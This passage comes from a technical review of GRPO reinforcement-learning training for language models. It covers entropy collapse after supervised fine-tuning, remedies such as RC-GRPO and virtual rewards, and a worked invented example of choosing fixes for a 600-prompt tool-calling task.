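Wang and colleagues trained on opinion, ethics and ambiguous questions, then tested on six datasets. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 72.8% accuracy with ordinary GRPO and 72.6% with the diversity reward. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 74.9% and 76.1%, respectively. The reward for answers that differ in meaning, described earlier, compares rollouts with each other. It gave clearer gains, but on open-ended writing. Both rewards are less useful for tasks with one correct output, because answers that differ in substance can't all be right.

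### When supervised training leaves the model too certain

Entropy can be too low before reinforcement learning begins. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to copy example answers, and then pick the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* tested this practice on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 5,000 programming problems for up to 5.8 epochs, then trained five checkpoints with GRPO for 400 steps each. The table shows averages over three runs per checkpoint.

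| SFT epochs | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@10 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 66.3% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 66.0% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 65.5% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 67.5% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 70.0% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

More SFT raised single-attempt accuracy from 15.1% to 18.7% but lowered the peak during GRPO by more than 30 percentage points. In the last column, which uses 128 samples per problem instead of 20, the gap between the shortest and longest SFT is only about four points. The 5.8-epoch model also scores above its own peak there, so the two evaluations are not comparable. That model ranks last in both, but the size of the drop from extra SFT differs. In the 128-sample evaluation, GRPO lowered pass@10 at every SFT length.

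The paper explains the damage with the threshold mentioned earlier, the solve rate below which most groups are unanimous. This threshold is about 0.69/G, or 8.3% for groups of eight. In one run from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, accuracy fell from 18.7% before GRPO to 8.5% at step 50 and 2.0% at step 200.

The paper calculates its 85% unanimity rate by applying the formula to that 2.0%, which is an average accuracy on test problems, so the rate is not a measured share of training groups. The threshold also doesn't explain why accuracy fell that far. The reward has no influence when a group is unanimous, and these runs had no KL penalty. Unanimous groups can therefore explain why the model failed to recover, but something else must have caused most of the early drop in accuracy.

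Two attempted remedies made results worse, though each was tested in only one run. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the 5.8-epoch model's peak from 52.7% to 46.1%. Label smoothing, which spreads a little of the target probability over the whole vocabulary during SFT, raised single-attempt accuracy to 60.0% before GRPO, but pass@10 never exceeded 21.4% during GRPO. Pass@10 can't be lower than single-attempt accuracy, so GRPO must have destroyed most of the model's ability by the first evaluation at step 50. A shortage of mixed groups probably didn't cause this, because at a solve rate of 0.6 only about 2% of groups are unanimous.

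By contrast, GRPO slightly improved the pass@10 of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B at all four SFT depths tested. This model started with an accuracy of 35% to 41%.

The researchers suggest treating a checkpoint as risky if its entropy is below 0.18, and stopping a run that loses more than half its entropy between steps 10 and 150. They calibrated both limits on the Qwen model, and their entropy probe covers only the start of the answer. Comparing two or three SFT checkpoints in short GRPO runs is a more direct test.

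### Asking for good and bad rollouts

RC-GRPO changes the supervised stage so that the model can produce different results on request. Zhong and colleagues fine-tune it on successful and failed attempts, each labeled in the prompt as high-reward or low-reward. During GRPO, each rollout in a group gets one of the two labels at random. After training, the model always gets the high-reward label.

If a fraction q of rollouts get the high label, and the labels' success rates differ by d, then

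average σ² ≥ ((G − 1)/G) q(1 − q) d²

For example, if the model succeeds 95% of the time with the high label and 5% of the time with the low one, an even mix of the two gives a solve rate of 50%. The share of unanimous groups of eight then drops from 66% to under 1%.

A larger σ doesn't guarantee a useful update, however. Suppose the high label always led to success and the low label always to failure. Every high-label rollout in a group would get the same positive advantage, and pushing all of them up equally has no effect on average. The model learns only from differences between rollouts with the same label, and updates from low-label rollouts help only if their effects carry over to the high label.

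The experiments used a test of multi-turn tool calling. The reported percentages imply 80 test tasks, so each task is worth 1.25 percentage points.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.25% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary SFT, then GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Ordinary SFT, then GRPO with labels | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| SFT on labelled successes and failures, then GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
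| Full RC-GRPO | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Most of the improvement came from the supervised stage. The labelled data raised Qwen's score by 25 points with ordinary GRPO. Adding labels during GRPO as well gained another nine tasks for Qwen but only two for Llama, and it helped neither model after ordinary SFT. A developer who already has saved failed attempts can therefore try the labelled fine-tuning first and leave GRPO unchanged.

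## Choosing fixes for a narrow verifiable task, with a worked example

Most comparisons so far use maths datasets with thousands of varied problems, so a developer with a few hundred similar prompts has less evidence to go on. In the studies closest to this situation, the prompts, instructions and starting model usually affected accuracy more than the advantage formula did.

### Phone agents and tool calls

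*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* trained an 8-billion-parameter model to operate phone apps. It altered some steps, for instance by covering part of the screen or changing the goal, so that the right response was to go back or stop. The verifier's scores for these actions are almost binary. During ordinary GRPO training, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48%.

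The remedy adds two virtual rewards, 0 and 1, to every group before computing the mean and σ. If all eight answers are wrong, each gets an advantage of −0.33. The virtual rewards also keep σ from falling below 0.22 at this group size. A second step applies the rescaling by spread described earlier.

| Training | Success on altered steps |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 71.2% |
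| SFT, then GRPO | 78.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO with virtual rewards | 79.3% |
| Full method | 80.2% |
| Full method, with no altered steps in the training data | 16.8% |

The full method scored two points higher than ordinary GRPO. Leaving altered steps out of the data lowered the score by 63 points. Rescaling without the virtual rewards lowered success to 72.7%.

Tool calling has a similar shortage of useful groups. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that only about 20% of prompts produced varied rewards, even after filtering out prompts that looked too easy or too hard. The useful prompts also changed during training, so they consider a one-off filter unreliable. Instead, they skip prompts whose rollouts were all correct in the last one or two epochs. For most of training, a prompt that was all correct in one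 epoch was more than 80% likely to be all correct in the next.

They also updated the model on only the rollouts whose rewards differed most, because updates took three to five times as much computation as generation. With both changes, training reached comparable accuracy 1.7 times as fast on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times as fast on multi-turn ones. The multi-turn speedup doesn't come from the two changes alone, because the faster method used 16 rollouts per prompt and the baseline used eight. Dropping rollouts sometimes hurt on single-turn tasks. Dynamic sampling made training significantly slower.

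Rewriting the system prompt raised Qwen3-4B's multi-turn score more than training did. The new prompt raised it from 22.7% to 37.2%, and reinforcement learning then brought it to 39.4%. Repeating the original instructions to match the new prompt's length gave only 23.6%. In a separate test, training on about 700 multi-turn examples lowered the score to 15.9%.

### Training on a single problem

Yiping Wang, Qing Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one maths problem. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. But the researchers attribute only 8.6 points of the gain to anything beyond correcting the answer format.

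Accuracy on the training problem approached 100% before step 100, yet test accuracy kept rising. This is consistent with unanimous groups having zero advantages, because each step sampled 128 groups of eight from the same problem. At 99% accuracy, about ten of those groups would still be mixed. The entropy bonus also acted on every group, and without it the model improved little after step 150.

The result depends on what the model can already do. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles, on which it initially scored 1.5%. Training on the full dataset raised its score to 42.6%, but training on one or two puzzles never raised it above 2.4%. The model didn't improve when trained on a puzzle it had failed in all 16 initial attempts, but when trained on one it had solved once in 16, it reached high accuracy on that puzzle within a few dozen steps.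 It also improved on puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. That is fairly encouraging for a developer who needs only one type of task.

When a prompt gives GRPO no signal, a teacher model can supply one. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes the answers and a stronger model scores every token. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, compared this with GRPO on the same single problem. The GRPO groups soon became nearly unanimous, and distillation gained more than twice as much over 1,000 steps. Distillation also worked on a problem the model never solved. The comparison favours distillation in one respect, because the teacher had already learned the skill. Many developers with a new task have no such teacher.

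### How varied a small prompt set needs to be

A small set of training problems can be enough if the model is already capable. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026), GRPO with 16 problems brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 69.8% on MATH, compared with 71.8% for the full dataset. With only eight problems, accuracy dropped on every benchmark.

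The difficulty of the training problems matters as well as their number. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on generated problems that were either all easy or an even mix of easy, medium and hard. The table shows test accuracy.

| Training prompts | Counting | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 26.1% |
| 100 easy | 21.9% | 49.9% |
| 100 mixed | 44.2% | 56.6% |
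| 500 easy | 44.2% | 53.1% |
| 500 mixed | 35.5% | 55.7% |

The counting run with 100 easy prompts collapsed. Its validation reward fell from 0.89 at step 150 to 0.59 at step 300, while the gradient norm spiked to more than 850 times its normal level. The counting reward included small terms for format and for the number of reasoning steps, whereas the spatial reward was purely binary, and none of the spatial runs collapsed. Amplification of small reward terms in all-correct groups could explain the collapse. But the tasks differ in other ways, Bauer and colleagues didn't measure σ, and each result comes from one run.

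Harder prompts help only if the answers fit within the token limit. On a third task, about graphs, the verifier could not extract an answer from 59–73% of completions, largely because they ran out of tokens. Training on 100 mixed prompts did not improve the model.

### An invented case with 600 prompts

This example is invented, but the arithmetic is exact. A developer has 600 prompts that each require one tool call. The verifier returns 1 if the call matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise.

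| Prompts | Solve rate p | Unanimous at G = 8 | Mixed groups per pass, G = 8 | Mixed groups per pass, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 hard | 0.02 | 85% | 36 | 66 |
| 180 medium | 0.3 | 6% | 170 | 179 |
| 180 easy | 0.97 | 78% | 39 | 69 |
| All 600 | 0.39 on average | 59% | about 245 | about 315 |

Doubling the group size lowers the share of unanimous groups from 59% to 47%. This yields only 29% more mixed groups, while the number of rollouts per pass doubles from 4,800 to 9,600.

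The developer should first check the verifier, then measure solve rates, fix the prompt set or the starting model, choose the reward, choose the denominator, filter, and consider entropy last. Each decision changes the numbers that later ones depend on. For example, a verifier that rejects valid calls makes prompts look harder than they are, which could lead the developer to replace good prompts.

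### Checking the verifier and measuring solve rates

The easy prompts produce only about 43 rejected answers per pass, few enough to read. Exact matching might reject an otherwise correct call because it spells out a default value or writes 3 as 3.0.

Some of the hard prompts may have wrong reference answers. Yiping Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong answers by changing the reference answer for their single training problem. MATH-500 accuracy was 74.8% with the original answer, 64.4% with a number the model never produced, and 57.0% with a wrong answer it could produce. Accuracy with the number it never produced was about the same as with no reward (65.4%), while the wrong answer it could produce trained the model toward the mistake.

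Measuring solve rates in two rounds saves computation. A first round of eight attempts per prompt takes 4,800 rollouts and leaves about 215 prompts with no success. A second round of 56 more attempts at each of those brings the total to about 16,800 rollouts, compared with 38,400 for 64 attempts at every prompt. Even after 64 attempts, 27% of the prompts with p = 0.02 would show no success.

### Fixing the prompts or the starting model

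Suppose clearer tool descriptions raise the hard prompts' solve rate from 0.02 to 0.1. Those prompts would then produce 137 mixed groups per pass instead of 36, with no extra rollouts. Doubling the group size instead would produce only 66. The developer should rewrite the tool descriptions before increasing the group size.

If that isn't enough, the developer can next try a short round of SFT on worked examples. Verma also puts SFT before changes to the reward. To choose among checkpoints, the developer should compare pass@64 as well as single-attempt accuracy. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* cites a study of hundreds of models in which pass@64, combined with held-out loss, predicted results after reinforcement learning far better than pass@1.

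The prompt set also has a gap between p = 0.02 and p = 0.3. If the hard prompts need four arguments and the medium ones need two, prompts with three arguments could fill it. The right mix will change as the model improves, which is why *Frontier Learning* (2026) argues for adapting the training data during the run. Sampling each easy prompt in only one pass out of five saves 24% of the rollouts and loses 13% of the mixed groups. Keeping some easy prompts lets the developer notice if the model starts to get worse at them.

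### A 0.1 reward for valid format

The developer now considers adding 0.1 to the reward for any call in a valid format, so that all-wrong groups provide some signal. The table shows how GRPO would then treat two groups of eight calls. In the first, every call is wrong and only one has a valid format. In the second, every call has a valid format and only one is correct.

| Denominator | Advantage of the one valid call | Advantage of the one correct call |
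|---|---|---|
| σ | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| σ with a floor of 0.1 | +0.875 | +2.65 |
| σ with a floor of 0.3 | +0.29 | +2.65 |
| None | +0.0875 | +0.875 |

Ordinary GRPO reinforces a wrong call in the right format as strongly as a correct call. These updates would also be common. If 80% of the wrong calls have a valid format, the hard prompts produce about 170 all-wrong groups per pass whose rewards differ only in format. That equals the number of mixed groups from the medium prompts.

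Whether format deserves that much weight depends on how the model fails on the hard prompts. If most failures are malformed calls, format deserves the weight at first, because no call can be correct without a valid format. The developer can then keep the ordinary denominator and remove the bonus once nearly all calls are valid. If most failures are valid calls with the wrong tool or argument, the bonus rewards something the model can already do, so a floor of 0.3 or no bonus is better. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* mentions a pilot with a 0.6-billion-parameter model in which a 0.1 format reward appeared to mask the signal for using tools.

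Partial credit for the call itself is closer to the goal. *ToolRL* (2025) scores the tool name, parameter names and parameter values separately and adds a format reward, so a call with one wrong value earns more than a call to the wrong tool. The developer should still track exact matches separately.

If exact match is the only reward, the developer can leave the denominator unchanged. GDPO is an option when there are several reward terms, but only if the developer gives the format term a low weight.

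### Filtering, then entropy

Dynamic sampling would need about 157 draws to fill a batch of 64 groups, so one pass through the data would provide fewer than four updates. Hard prompts make up 40% of the dataset but would supply 15% of the groups kept, while medium prompts would supply 69% and easy ones 16%.

The amount of sampling needed rises as the model learns. Once the medium prompts also reach p = 0.97, 81% of groups are unanimous, so each kept group takes 5.3 draws, and more than two-thirds of the kept groups come from prompts the model has nearly mastered. Skipping recently all-correct prompts, as Liu, Qian and colleagues do, avoids much of this extra sampling and needs only a counter for each prompt. Any filter should use only the exact-match result.

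Entropy comes last because low entropy explains only some all-wrong groups. If eight failed calls for the same prompt are nearly identical, the developer can try a higher temperature before adding an entropy bonus. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* found that a simple bonus often made the text incoherent in few-shot training too. If SFT lowered the model's entropy too far, returning to an earlier checkpoint or fine-tuning on labelled successes and failures, as in RC-GRPO, addresses the cause more directly.

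### When to stop training

Training accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. After the fifth epoch, training accuracy rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but validation accuracy stayed around 72%. Over the full run, the share of training weight on problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%.

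The single-problem runs kept improving slowly long after training accuracy had levelled off. One gained 3.4 points on average between steps 100 and 1,540, which took about 1.5 million rollouts. By step 1,860, its answers to the training problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, although its answers to test problems remained readable. On a narrow task, real inputs closely resemble the training prompts, so gibberish in answers to those prompts is a reason to stop training even if results on a broader test look fine.

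The developer should therefore use accuracy on held-out prompts of the same type to decide when to stop training. With 200 prompts and an accuracy near 39%, one evaluation has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a single small drop could be noise. A reasonable rule is to stop after several evaluations without improvement and keep the best checkpoint. The developer should also save checkpoints often, because Bauer and colleagues' collapsed run lost much of its validation reward within 150 steps.

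Training should also stop if the remaining mixed groups mostly reflect verifier errors. If the model's wrong answers are genuine and 97% isn't reliable enough, the developer can make mastered prompts harder. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) does this by starting rollouts from the opening of an earlier wrong answer.

### Comparing the fixes

The ratings in the table reflect how directly experiments have tested each fix and how well the results apply to a narrow task with an automatic checker.

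| Fix | Failure it addresses | Cost | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the verifier | Spurious updates, false all-wrong groups | A few hours of reading | Strong: experiments with deliberate flaws | A looser check accepts wrong answers |
| Add prompts of intermediate difficulty | All-wrong and all-correct groups | New prompts and solve-rate measurements | Moderate: consistent direction, few repeated runs | Answers exceed the token limit |
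| Improve instructions or use short SFT | All-wrong groups | Low for instructions, worked examples for SFT | Moderate: large gains on narrow tasks | Too much SFT makes rollouts alike |
| Increase G | Unanimous groups | Rollouts grow in proportion | Moderate: exact arithmetic, modest accuracy gains | No help at p = 0 or 1 |
| Give partial credit | All-wrong groups | Reward design and testing | Mixed: depends on the components | The model learns only the easy part |
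| Set a variance floor | Amplified small differences | Almost none | Weak: arithmetic, no isolated test | A high floor weakens real successes |
| Remove division by σ | Amplified small differences | Almost none, perhaps a new learning rate | Mixed: helped writing, hurt one tool-calling model | Rewards with large ranges dominate |
| Skip recently mastered prompts | All-correct groups | A counter per prompt | Moderate: faster training in two studies | Forgetting goes unnoticed |
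| Use dynamic sampling | Unanimous groups | 2.5 times the rollouts in the invented case | Mixed: smaller gains at equal rollouts | Late batches fill with verifier errors |
| Use virtual rewards or a fixed baseline | Unanimous groups | No extra rollouts | Weak: several gains over poor baselines | Noisy updates narrow the policy |
| Distil from a teacher | All-wrong and all-correct groups | A stronger model that knows the task | Moderate: one study, several task types | The teacher's mistakes carry over |
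| Raise entropy | Nearly identical rollouts | Low, but needs tuning | Weak: results vary by model and run | Incoherent text |
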